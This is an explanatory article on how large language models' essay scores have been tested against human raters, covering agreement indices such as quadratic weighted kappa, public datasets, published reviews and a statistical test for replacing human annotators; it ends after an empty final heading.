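# Large language models as essay raters: how their accuracy has been tested against human experts

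## How essays are scored and how agreement between raters is measured

Automated essay scoring is the use of computer programs to score student writing. Testing organisations have used such programs since the late 1990s, mostly alongside human examiners. Developers must train each of the older programs on hundreds or thousands of essays that people have already scored. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can score essays without this training. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone has been able to give an LLM an essay and scoring instructions and get a score within seconds.

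Researchers nearly always test the accuracy of a model's scores by having it score essays that human experts have also scored, then calculating how closely the two sets of scores agree. Their results range from no agreement to near-perfect agreement. This variation comes partly from the models, and partly from how the human scores were produced and which index the researchers used to measure agreement. The choice of index matters because the same scores can show perfect agreement on one index and almost none on another.

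### Rubrics, raters and double marking

An essay is a constructed response, which means the student writes an answer instead of choosing one from a list. The person or program that scores the essay is called the rater. The rater uses a rubric, which describes what a response must show to earn each score.

McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, describes how the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit organisation that runs the GRE and TOEFL tests, trains and qualifies its raters. Trainees first study scored sample responses and the reasons for the scores. They then score practice responses and discuss them. Finally, they take a qualifying test, in which each trainee scores a set of responses alone. Those who fall short of a required level of agreement get retraining and one more attempt, and a second failure bars them from scoring that shift. Raters who pass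 must requalify at the start of every shift.

Checks on raters continue once live scoring begins. Raters work in teams of six to ten under a scoring leader, who rereads a random sample of their work. Staff also mix in "validity responses", which are clear examples of a score level that at least two experts have independently agreed on. Raters do not know which responses these are. A second rater independently scores some or all responses, a practice known as double marking or double scoring. Raters may also rescore responses from an earlier year to show whether scoring standards have changed.

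McClellan distinguishes validity responses, which test whether a rater is correct, as far as experts can settle that, from double marking, which tests only whether two raters are consistent with each other. Two raters can agree and both be wrong. However, validity responses are few and chosen to be clear-cut, while a random double-marked sample includes the borderline essays that raters struggle with. Most studies of LLMs resemble double marking, with the model as the second rater.

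Testing programmes take these precautions because human raters err in known ways. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, notes that some raters are consistently severe or lenient, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some let one striking feature of an essay influence their judgement of the rest, which researchers call the halo effect. Raters can also drift, applying the rubric differently over time. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, treat repeated qualifying tests as a control on drift. Even raters without these habits often disagree about the same essay. Education Week (1995) reported that Ellis Page, the pioneer of computer scoring, and a co-author put the typical correlation between two judges at about 0.50 or 0.60.

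When two raters differ, the programme needs a rule for reaching a single score. Testers call it adjudication when this involves another rater. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading and language arts tests, describes a simple rule. Two people read every essay that goes to human scoring. If their scores are the same or one point apart, the student receives the sum, so a 2 and a 3 make 5. If the scores are further apart, an expert reads the essay and the student receives double the expert's score. For example, if the first two readers give 1 and 3 and the expert gives 2, the student receives 4. Other programmes keep all the ratings. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) describes a case in which each response gets one human and one automated score. If the two differ by more than a point, a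 second person scores the response and the programme averages all three scores.

Depending on the study, "the human score" may be one person's rating, a sum or average of ratings, or an expert's ruling. An average of two ratings contains less chance error than a single rating, and a model that predicts the average well may still agree only moderately with either rater.

Rubrics also differ in how many scores the rater gives. In holistic scoring, the rater gives one score for the whole essay. ETS scores GRE essays this way, on a six-point scale. In analytic scoring, the rater gives separate scores for traits such as content, organisation and grammar. Texas uses two traits, ideas (0 to 3) and conventions (0 to 2). The Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), which owns the GMAT business-school test, commissioned the testing company ACT to turn its six-point holistic rubric into four analytic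 ones, hoping that users would learn more from separate scores. Trait scores are rarely independent, though, because of the halo effect and sometimes also the scoring rules. In Texas, an essay that gets 0 for ideas automatically gets 0 for conventions.

### Scoring by computer before language models

Page argued in 1966 that computers could score essays, and his program, Project Essay Grade, soon followed. He used the word "trins" for the qualities that human judges care about, such as good word choice. Computers of the day could not measure trins, so Page looked for "proxes", countable features that tend to go with them, such as the proportion of uncommon words. His first trial used 272 essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12, each rated by at least four teachers. According to Open Oregon's *Robo-Grader*, a textbook chapter on the program's history, thirty proxes had a multiple correlation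 of 0.71 with the human scores, which is the correlation between those scores and the best weighted sum of the proxes. A second set of essays gave the same figure.

Computing was too expensive in the 1960s for the method to spread. Page returned to it around 1990 and, as Education Week described, tested the program against human raters on essays from an ETS examination for new teachers. ETS then built its own system, e-rater, and put it into commercial use in 1999. E-rater also combines measured features into a score, but its features are closer to what teachers look for. *Automated Essay Scoring with the E-rater System* lists word choice, grammar and mechanics, organisation and development, and vocabulary that suits the topic. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, cut the features to a small set and showed how one scoring model could serve all the prompts,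 or essay questions, of a test.

Programs that score essays by counting features can be fooled. Zhang describes an experiment in which writers tried to trick an early version of e-rater. One very long essay repeated several paragraphs 37 times. E-rater gave it the highest possible score, and human raters gave it the lowest. ETS fixed that fault, but in 2013 Zhang still judged automated scoring too immature to be used alone where results have serious consequences for the test taker. For TOEFL essays, ETS combined the automated score with a human rating. For GRE essays, it based the reported score only on human ratings and used e-rater as a check. If e-rater and the human rater differed widely, another person rated the essay.

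The Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) of 2012 shaped later research more than any other event. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, paid for a public competition on the website Kaggle, in which participants tried to predict human scores on essays from eight prompts. Alongside it, nine developers of scoring systems ran theirs on part of the same data. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported that the systems were as accurate as human readers, and the claim got wide publicity. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, rejects the claim, arguing that the study never defined the writing ability it meant to measure and that half the samples were single paragraphs, not essays. The comparison is also open to objection because, in four of the eight sets, the official score was the higher of the two human scores whenever the raters disagreed. A system could learn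 to round up, but a human rater scoring alone could not know when to do so.

In the years after ASAP, researchers moved from hand-picked features to neural networks that learn their own. The most widely used were encoder models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording. A developer then adds a small layer and trains the model to predict scores from those numbers. BERT accepts only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which is too few for many essays, so developers must cut or split long texts. Feature-based methods are therefore still in use, and *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (2026) compares them with encoder models on long essays.

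All these programs are trained on human scores, and as Zhang points out, they can pick up human raters' biases along with their standards. In spring 2024 Texas used an engine from Cambium Assessment to score about 9.7 million written responses, and no human read roughly 72% of them. Cambium trains the engine on human-scored answers from the same test, then tests it on others that were held back. The engine also estimates how likely each of its scores is to match a human's, and the responses with the lowest estimates go to people.

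### Using a language model as a rater

The simplest way to get a score from an LLM is zero-shot scoring. The researcher writes instructions for the model, called a prompt, which usually contain the rubric, the essay question, the essay and a request for a score in a fixed format. The model is given no scored examples from the test, so it has only the rubric's wording and its general training to distinguish a 3 from a 4.

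In few-shot scoring, the researcher adds a few essays with their human scores to the prompt. Much like the sample responses given to trainee raters, these examples show where on the scale the experts who scored them place writing of a given quality. The choice of examples matters because three strong essays give the model little information about where the bottom of the scale lies.

In fine-tuning, the developer changes the model's internal parameters by training it on many human-scored essays. A fine-tuned LLM is a trained scoring system, like e-rater or a fine-tuned BERT, and its results are weak evidence of how the same model would score essays from instructions alone. In some designs, the LLM does only part of the job. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026), for example, is about generative AI that summarises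 essays as a step towards scoring them. In calibration, the researcher leaves the model unchanged and afterwards uses a small human-scored sample to map its scores onto the human scale.

An LLM generates text with some randomness, so the same essay may get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Researchers can reduce the randomness, or collect several scores and use the average or the most common one. They can also choose whether to ask for a score alone or for reasons first. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a conference paper from April 2026, shows how much such choices can matter in combination. The study used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to score school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With a prompt built around the rubric, scored examples and repeated scoring, kappa (an agreement index corrected for chance) was between 0.731 and 0.754. Without context in the prompts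 or human oversight, it fell to −0.051, slightly worse than chance. The study made both changes at once, so the result does not show which one caused the drop.

### The public datasets

Human scoring is expensive, so most researchers rely on a few public collections. ASAP is the most common by far. Li and Ng (2024), in *ICLE++*, observe that researchers had tested most recent scoring models only on ASAP. It holds almost 13,000 essays by American pupils in grades 7 to 10, divided into eight sets that differ widely. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) gives average lengths from 94 words in set 4 to 605 in set 8, and score ranges from 0–3 to 10–60. In sets 3 to 6, students answer questions about a text they have read, and their answers average 94 to 154 words, which explains Perelman's complaint about paragraphs.

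ASAP-SAS is the companion collection of short answers, from a second competition. Students write a few sentences on science or reading questions. Answers to the first four questions average between 46 and 65 words and are scored on scales of 0–2 or 0–3. Scoring them mostly means checking for the right content, which differs from judging a two-page argument.

TOEFL11 contains about 12,000 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English, by native speakers of eleven other languages. The essays are scored at only three levels (low, medium and high), and researchers need a license to use them.

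Two newer collections fix some of ASAP's faults. PERSUADE came from a project by Georgia State University and The Learning Agency, an American education research organisation. *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* describes version 2.0, which has more than 25,000 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12, on 15 prompts. Some students wrote from their own knowledge and others from sources. It also describes each writer's background. *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASAP 2.0, which has about 25,000 source-based argumentative essays by American secondary students. Unlike the original ASAP, it has consistent rubrics, the source texts that students read, and demographic data. Despite its name, it is a new set of essays, so results on ASAP do not apply to it.

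### The indices of agreement

Exact agreement is the share of essays on which two raters give the same score. Adjacent agreement is the share on which their scores differ by at most one point, so it includes exact matches. Both depend heavily on the scale. On a 0–2 scale, for example, raters miss adjacent agreement only when one gives a 0 and the other a 2.

Mean absolute error is the average distance in points between the model's score and the human score, regardless of which is higher. Signed bias is the average of the model's score minus the human score, so it is negative if the model is more severe than the human rater and positive if it is more lenient. To compare tests with different scales, researchers often divide the bias by the standard deviation of the scores, as Texas does, and call the result the standardised mean difference.

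Correlation measures how closely two raters' scores rise and fall together, not whether the scores match. Pearson's r is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope or height. Spearman's rho is the same calculation on ranks, with tied essays sharing the average of their ranks, so it measures only how similarly the two raters order the essays. Both coefficients stay the same if one rater takes a point off every essay.

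Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) tries to cover order, level and spread in one number. It was the official metric of both ASAP competitions, and studies well outside them have adopted it, among them *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025). Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), who synthesised 65 studies of LLM essay scoring, name it first among the usual indices, ahead of Pearson's r and Spearman's rho. The standard definition is

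$$w_{ij} = \left(\frac{i-j}{N-1}\right)^2, \qquad \text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} O_{ij}\,w_{ij}}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} E_{ij}\,w_{ij}}$$

Here O<sub>ij</sub> is the number of essays to which the human gave score i and the model gave score j. E<sub>ij</sub> is the number expected if each rater gave each score as often as they actually did, but independently of the other rater. N is the number of points on the scale. The weight w<sub>ij</sub> penalizes larger gaps more heavily. On a six-point scale, a one-point gap has a weight of 1/25 and a five-point gap has a weight of 1. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

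The formula looks more complicated than it is. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, show that the tables are unnecessary. The factor (N−1)² appears above and below the line and cancels. What remains on top is the sum of the squared differences between the two raters' scores. Underneath is the sum one would expect if each human score met a model score at random. Per essay, that expected squared difference is the variance of the human scores, plus the variance of the model's scores, plus the squared difference between their means. A little algebra then gives

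$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(h,m)}{\text{var}(h) + \text{var}(m) + (\bar{h} - \bar{m})^2}$$

where h stands for the human scores, m for the model's, and the covariance and variances divide by the number of essays, not by one less. In this form it is plain what lowers QWK. A difference in average score adds to the denominator. So does a mismatch in spread, because the sum of two variances is always at least twice the product of the standard deviations. For positively related scores, then, QWK can never exceed Pearson's r, and it equals r only when the two raters have the same mean and the same variance.

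Vaughn and Justice also work out how a simple trained system can maximise QWK. Ordinary least-squares fitting minimises squared error, but its predictions bunch closer to the middle than the human scores do. Stretching those predictions until their spread matches that of the human scores gives the highest QWK. With a correlation of 0.6, this raises QWK from 0.53 to 0.60 but also increases the average squared error, so tuning a system for one measure may make it worse on another.

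Many papers use verbal labels for ranges of QWK values. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of trait-by-trait scoring, uses the common ones, which are moderate from 0.4, substantial from 0.6 and almost perfect from 0.8. It also warns that QWK depends on the distribution of scores and on the scale. The second formula supports this criticism, since the same errors lower QWK more when the essays are all of similar quality.

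### Eight essays and three raters

Suppose human experts score eight essays 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and three other raters score the same essays. Rater A scores every essay one point lower than the experts do. Rater B gives only 3s and 4s. Rater C gives every essay a 4.

| Rater | Scores | Exact | Adjacent | Mean absolute error | Signed bias | Pearson's r | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
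| A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0% | 100% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 25% | 75% | 1.0 | +0.5 | undefined | 0 |

The human scores have a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 1.25. Rater A's scores have a mean of 2.5, the same variance, and a covariance of 1.25 with the human scores. Rater A's QWK is (2 × 1.25) / (1.25 + 1.25 + 1), or 0.71. Rater B's scores have the same mean as the human scores, but their variance is only 0.25 and their covariance with the human scores is 0.5, so QWK is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Rater C's scores do not vary, so their covariance with the human scores and their QWK are both zero, and Pearson's r is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. Spearman's rho matches Pearson's r for all three raters.

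Rater A puts all eight essays in the right order but scores each one point too low. Exact agreement is therefore zero, which understates how closely A's scores follow the experts'. The correlation is 1.00, which hides an error that matters to a student who needed a 3 to pass and got a 2. A's QWK is 0.71 even though A never gives the same score as the experts, so QWK is not even roughly the probability above chance that two raters agree, although *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* describes it that way.

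Rater B has a different fault, score compression, which means it scores the weakest essays too high and the strongest too low. Signed bias doesn't detect this because the errors cancel to zero. Adjacent agreement doesn't detect it either, at 100%, and a correlation of 0.89 barely indicates it. Stretching B's scores would restore their spread but wouldn't fully correct them, because B gave a 3 both to the essays the experts scored 2 and to those they scored 3, and no adjustment of the scores can separate the two groups.

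Rater C could have assigned these scores without reading the essays, yet C's adjacent agreement is 75% and its exact agreement is higher than Rater A's. If six of the eight essays had deserved a 4, C's exact agreement would also have been 75%. Scores on real tests often cluster in the middle like this, so a raw agreement rate means little without the distribution of scores. Mean absolute error doesn't distinguish C from A either, since it is 1.0 for both.

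QWK is the only index in the table that ranks C correctly, but it does not separate A from B. Their values, 0.71 and 0.67, are close even though one model's fault is in the level of its scores and the other's is in their spread. A would pass and B would fail at 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring, although B matches the experts exactly on half the essays and has half A's average error. Reporting the means and standard deviations alongside QWK, or preferably the full table of human scores against model scores, would show which fault a model has.

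Differences in scale length make it harder to compare agreement between tests. ETS warns that shorter scales tend to give higher exact agreement and lower quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* reports a QWK of 0.721 for both set 1 and set 7 of the ASAP essays. Exact agreement is 65% on set 1, which is scored from 2 to 12, and 29% on set 7, which is scored from 2 to 24.

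## What reviews of the research report, and why the studies are hard to compare

Several research teams have reviewed studies comparing LLM scores with human scores, and all found that the results vary widely. Only one of the reviews discussed here is a meta-analysis, which combines published results statistically, and it covers short answers, not essays.

### Reviews of essay scoring

Li and colleagues, led from Georgia State University, searched for studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. Studies had to be in English, use a generative model such as GPT or Claude to score essays, and report at least one figure for agreement with human scores. The team excluded studies of encoder models such as BERT, which cannot work from instructions. It accepted preprints and conference papers as well as journal articles. From 248 abstracts, it selected 106 papers to read in full and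 kept 65, rejecting most of the others because they gave no figures for agreement.

The 65 studies in the synthesis mostly tested how OpenAI's models of 2022 to 2024 scored essays by learners of English. Researchers used GPT-4 in 32 studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, but Claude in only five and Gemini in three. The essays were in English in 53 studies, and the task was part of a language course or language test in 55. Undergraduates wrote the essays in 24 studies and secondary pupils in 19, but only three studies looked at elementary pupils.

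Forty of the studies reported QWK. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues gave the full range as −0.10 to 0.97. Their abstract called agreement "generally moderate to good" and put most values between 0.30 and 0.80, a range that set aside extreme values, such as those below 0.10 or above 0.90. They dropped the phrase from the current version, dated May 2026. There they compare the results with 0.70, the QWK that ETS researchers prefer for automated scoring, and note that many fall short. They now say the evidence does not show whether agreement is high enough to justify using LLMs to score essays. Both versions cover the same 65 studies, so the change is in how Li and colleagues judge the evidence.

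Li and colleagues also chose not to calculate an average, because a meta-analysis needs comparable estimates and the studies did not provide them. Some authors reported only their best result, some an average over several runs or prompts, and others a range. Results could vary as much within a study as between studies. Lee and colleagues (2024), for instance, obtained QWK values from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the dataset. Li and colleagues noticed some tendencies. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, agreement was higher with detailed rubrics and scored examples, and studies on public datasets tended to report higher values than studies of classroom writing. They present these only as observations, because the studies did not vary these conditions systematically.

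Other reviewers defined the field differently. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An early review of generative language models in automated writing evaluation*, covered 29 studies, of which 14 used ASAP and five used TOEFL11. They concluded that general language models "hold promise" for evaluating writing. Given the tendency just described, a review that relies so heavily on public datasets may overstate how well these models score classroom writing.

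Emirtekin (2025), in *Large Language Model-Powered Automated Assessment*, reviewed 49 journal articles published between 2018 and October 2024. He counted BERT as a large language model and included short answers as well as essays. His highest QWK, 0.99, comes from research by Clauser and colleagues on short answers in medical examinations, so it doesn't show how well a chatbot marks essays. A comparison of GPT-4 with one experienced human rater found some of the lowest agreement, with a correlation of 0.36 and an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.45. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between essays rather than from raters or chance. The review is also inconsistent about which model produced one pair of figures, an ICC of 0.927 and a correlation of 0.731, attributing them to GPT-4 in one passage and to Claude 2 in another.

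Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, set stricter limits. They included 46 studies, published up to October 2025, in which generative models scored argumentative essays in English. GPT models appear in 40 of them. The reviewers sorted the 24 studies that used QWK into the usual verbal bands:

| QWK | Label | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 2 |
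| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 8 |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 9 |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | 5 |

Fourteen of the 24 studies, or 58%, are above 0.60, compared with 73% of the 15 studies in Emirtekin's review. Part of the difference is probably because he included fine-tuned BERT models, which learn from human scores on the same kind of test. Favero and colleagues also found that LLMs matched or beat the best trained scoring systems in four studies and fell short in seven.

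This table puts each study in one band, although most studies report many values. The study by Lee and colleagues is in the moderate band, but only the upper part of its range of 0.03 to 0.59 fits there. If the reviewers classified other studies in the same way, the table makes typical performance look better than it is.

The reviews also share much of their evidence. More than fifteen studies appear in both Li and colleagues' list and Favero and colleagues' list, so where the two reviews report similar ranges, it is partly because they describe the same papers.

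Two more reviews came out in 2026. *Generative artificial intelligence for automated writing evaluation*, in the journal *Assessing Writing*, covers 96 studies from 2022 to early 2025. It reports that generative AI matches human raters on surface-level accuracy, but concludes that unresolved doubts about validity and equity limit its use where the stakes are high. *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI* covers 107 studies published since January 2023 and is more optimistic about accuracy. Its preliminary finding is that prompted LLMs are "achieving parity" with trained transformer models, the family that includes BERT. This appears to conflict with the count of four against seven above. However, the two reviews cover different kinds of task, and the larger one is a self-described work in progress.

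### A meta-analysis of short-answer scoring

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, avoided some of these problems by using one dataset and one index. He gathered 890 QWK values from eight studies of ASAP-SAS, the public collection of short answers by school students. Each value is for one model, trained or prompted in one way, on one of the ten questions. Five questions are about science and five are about a text the students had read.

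One study supplied 360 of the 890 values, and results on the same question or from the same model tend to be similar, so the values are not independent. Hardy therefore used mixed-effects regression, which estimates how much a feature such as the type of model raises or lowers agreement on average, while allowing each study, model, training method and question to have its own typical level. He fitted six versions. In the most complex one, which questions are hard can vary by study, model or training method. He then refitted the last version with Bayesian methods, which work better when there are few studies.

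QWK cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.05 means more at 0.90 than at 0.50. To allow for this, Hardy converted each value to another scale before fitting the models:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\text{QWK}}{1-\text{QWK}}$$

Effects add up on the z scale, and the results have to be converted back to QWK at the end.

The main result concerns the difference between GPT-style models, which generate text one token at a time, and encoders such as BERT, which read the whole text in both directions. In the abstract, Hardy writes that GPT-style models "underperform encoders by 0.37". It is easy to read this as a drop of 0.37 in QWK, but that is not what it means. The Bayesian estimate is a drop of about 0.39 on the z scale, and 0.37 is what comes out when that coefficient is converted back by itself. The actual drop in QWK depends on the starting point. For models with the most common type of tokeniser,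 the component that splits text into tokens, the estimated baseline is a QWK of 0.78, or 1.05 on the z scale. Subtracting 0.39 leaves 0.66, which converts back to a QWK of about 0.58. The drop is therefore 0.20. The same calculation for other starting points, and for the effect of a reading question (−0.21 on the z scale), gives these values:

| Starting QWK | With a GPT-style model | With a reading question |
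|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Hardy warns readers to rely only on the direction of his estimates, not their size. For GPT-style models, even the direction is less certain than the abstract suggests. The estimate is negative in all seven versions of the analysis, but the 95% interval includes zero in four of them. Hardy also repeated the analysis without two studies in which he had found errors, which left 490 values. The estimate was again negative in all nine versions of this analysis, but the interval included zero in eight.

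The two types of model were also rarely used in the same way. According to the paper's counts, about 320 of the values come from BERT and similar models, all of which researchers had fine-tuned on human-scored answers. The other 570 come from generative models, and in 490 of those cases the researchers had only written a prompt. The comparison between architectures is therefore largely a comparison between fine-tuned and prompted models. Hardy includes the training method in his regression, but with so little overlap the regression cannot separate the effects of architecture and training method well. His data support the claim that fine-tuned encoders agreed with human raters better than prompted generative models did, but they are weaker evidence that generating text token by token is the cause of the difference.

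Agreement was also lower on the reading questions, and this result is firmer because the interval excludes zero in every version. Hardy argues that learning to predict the next word makes a model good at fluent text but not at judging whether a child has understood a story. If he were right, GPT-style models should lose more on reading questions than encoders do. His own estimate of that difference is close to zero, so whatever makes the reading questions harder seems to affect both kinds of model.

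Hardy also found no link between how well two human raters agreed on a question and how well the models agreed with humans. The clearest case is Question 7, in which students read an 876-word story, name one trait of a character called Rose and support it with a detail. Human raters agreed almost perfectly, with a QWK of 0.968, while the best earlier automated system reached 0.734 and GPT-4 only 0.495. Many students wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "caring for her sister", which are a passing emotion and an action, not traits. The models often failed to make this distinction, which human raters made easily. In informal trials, Hardy gave models fuller instructions, the whole story and a request to reason first, and saw little improvement.

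The example shows that a question can be easy for people and hard for a model. The lack of a relationship between human agreement and model performance is less certain as a general finding, because ten questions give only ten values for human agreement. The Bayesian interval runs from −0.27 to 0.28, which is consistent with a moderate positive or negative relationship.

These findings all come from models that are now old. The most recent are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025. The others include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and early open models from Meta and Mistral. Hardy concludes that larger models and better prompts will not solve the problem, but his data cannot show whether this holds for later generations. Within his data, the effect of model size is small and changes sign when he removes the two faulty studies.

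The paper also contains a small experiment on race. On 1 May 2024, Hardy gave ChatGPT a third-grade pupil's story about an astronaut and asked for feedback and a score from 0 to 2 for spelling, grammar and punctuation. He ran two prompts that differed by one word. The score was 1 when the prompt described the writer as a White student and 0 when it described the writer as a Black student, and the feedback changed from "several" errors to "numerous" errors. Hardy ran each prompt only once, and ChatGPT can score the same essay differently from one run to the next, so the experiment cannot show that the word caused the difference. He uses it to illustrate how easily a teacher who asks only once could get such a result. To measure a bias, a researcher would need to repeat both prompts many times on many essays.

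### Inconsistent and selective reporting

The most popular index, QWK, appears in only 40 of the 65 studies that Li and colleagues collected, 24 of the 46 reviewed by Favero and colleagues, and 41.8% of those in *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI*. Other studies report correlations, ICCs, simple kappas or the percentage of exact matches. These figures are not directly comparable. A correlation of 0.80 in one paper and a QWK of 0.65 in another may describe equally good scoring, because scoring too severely or too leniently lowers QWK but not correlation.

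Small samples add a good deal of noise. Favero and colleagues found 20 datasets that were each created for a single study. Of these, 14 had 120 essays or fewer, and the smallest had three. Suppose the QWK in a study of 120 essays is 0.60. If QWK behaves roughly like a correlation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.70. That interval excludes very poor agreement, but it includes both the usual minimum of 0.70 and values well below it.

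Noise of this size becomes bias when researchers report only their best result. Suppose ten prompts each have a true QWK of 0.60, and each is tested on a separate sample of 120 essays. The best of the ten will score about 0.68 on average, by luck. Researchers usually test all their prompts on the same essays, so the errors tend to be correlated and the inflation is smaller. They can avoid it by choosing the prompt on one set of essays and reporting its result on another. Li and colleagues suggest that computer scientists, who aim to improve a system, often publish its best performance, whereas researchers in education and linguistics are more likely to give all their results.

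Many papers also leave out information needed to explain a high or low figure. Li and colleagues had to drop prompting and fine-tuning as variables because too many papers included too little information about them. This is a serious gap, since these are the choices a school or testing organisation could copy. A study that scores each essay only once also can't show whether the model's scores are stable. In the review by Favero and colleagues, nine studies found that scores were stable when a model scored the same essays again, and six found substantial changes.

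The human scoring is often just as poorly documented. Of the 29 datasets that Favero and colleagues examined, ten used one rater per essay and five did not include the number of raters. Low agreement between model and human scores in such a study may be due to poor human scoring as much as to a poor model.

Some published figures are probably mistakes. Hardy discarded one study's results for an entire question because they looked like random scoring. He could not reproduce them with GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and he suspects that the researchers matched the answers with the wrong scores. A reviewer who recorded the lowest value in each paper would have counted this probable error as a failure of the model.

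Hardy's most serious charge is that researchers hide poor results. He found 75 papers that had tested pretrained language models on ASAP-SAS, but 65 did not qualify for his analysis because they did not use QWK, the dataset's official metric, or did not cover all ten questions. He says that the missing questions tend to be those on which fuller studies found low agreement, and that some researchers invented their own metrics or relied on accuracy, which looks high when most answers get the same score. If he is right, the published results on this dataset are too favourable as a whole. But Hardy deliberately does not name the papers, so readers cannot check the pattern or look for more innocent reasons, such as the cost of running a model on every question. His account of the selection is also not quite consistent. He says that nine studies qualified and that he then excluded three, but his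 analysis includes eight.

For essays, Li and colleagues propose that a future meta-analysis include only studies of standard datasets such as ASAP or TOEFL11, where the writers, tasks and human scores are the same from study to study. The analysis could then estimate the effect of the model and the prompt. Experience with short answers suggests that few studies would qualify. The analysis would also leave out the classroom essays on which reported agreement tends to be lower.

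## The view that a language model can stand in for a human rater

No one knows the true score of an essay. A testing programme has only the judgement of one rater, or of two raters who may disagree. Researchers who think LLMs can do a rater's work therefore argue that a model only has to agree with human raters as well as another trained person would, and they object to treating the human score as the right answer. Testing specialists already held older scoring programs to this standard. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace it to guidelines that Ramineni and Williamson published in 2013.

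The same QWK can be good or bad under this standard. If two trained raters reach 0.60 on a set of essays, a programme that replaces one of them with a model at 0.60 loses no agreement and saves money. If the raters reach 0.80, that model is a poor substitute. Researchers can make this comparison only if at least two people scored each essay, and many datasets have only one human score per essay.

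### How the alternative annotator test works

With a panel of several raters, it is less obvious how to compare a model with "another human", and a small difference in agreement may be due to chance. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that gives a yes or no answer. An annotator is anyone who labels or scores items, so the test also suits essay raters. It needs at least three of them and between 50 and 100 items that they have scored. The steps are as follows:

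1. Leave out one human rater and keep the others as the reference group.
2. For each essay, calculate how closely the model's score matches the group's scores, and do the same for the left-out rater. If the scores are categories, closeness is the share of the group that gave the same score. If they are continuous, it depends on the squared differences.
3. Calculate the share of essays on which the model came at least as close to the group as the left-out rater did (ρ<sup>f</sup>), and the share on which the rater came at least as close as the model (ρ<sup>h</sup>). Ties count towards both.
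4. Test whether ρ<sup>f</sup> is greater than ρ<sup>h</sup> − ε. The term ε is an allowance in the model's favour, because a model costs less than a person.
5. Repeat this for every human rater, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. Count the raters whom the model beat. It passes if it beat at least half of them.

The fourth step uses a paired t-test on the essay-by-essay results:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \bar{d} = \rho^h - \rho^f$$

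Here n is the number of essays and s is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose that on 100 essays the model comes closer to the group 10 times, the left-out rater comes closer 12 times, and they tie 78 times. Then ρ<sup>f</sup> is 0.88, ρ<sup>h</sup> is 0.90 and the average difference is 0.02. With ε at 0.15, the value Calderon and colleagues suggest for skilled raters, t is about −2.8 and the model wins. With ε at 0, t is about +0.4 and the model does not win. The allowance therefore means that a model can pass while doing slightly worse than the people it would replace.

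The test is also easier to pass when the human raters disagree. When three raters judge a yes/no criterion and one is left out, the other two may disagree. The model and the left-out rater then each match exactly one of them whatever they answer, so the essay is a tie. A model that guessed at random could often pass against raters who were also guessing. Lopsided scores cause a similar problem. If 95% of essays deserve a yes, a model that always answers yes loses on only about 5%, well within the allowance. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced data.

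They tested six models from 2024 or earlier with the standard version, on ten datasets of language and image tasks. At least one model passed on nine of the ten. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to panels in which different people score different items, which is common in essay marking. It compares agreement within an all-human panel with agreement after a model replaces one member, and supports the replacement only if the mixed panel is not statistically worse. In its trials on real data, LLMs passed in about half the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

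### Open models and German student responses

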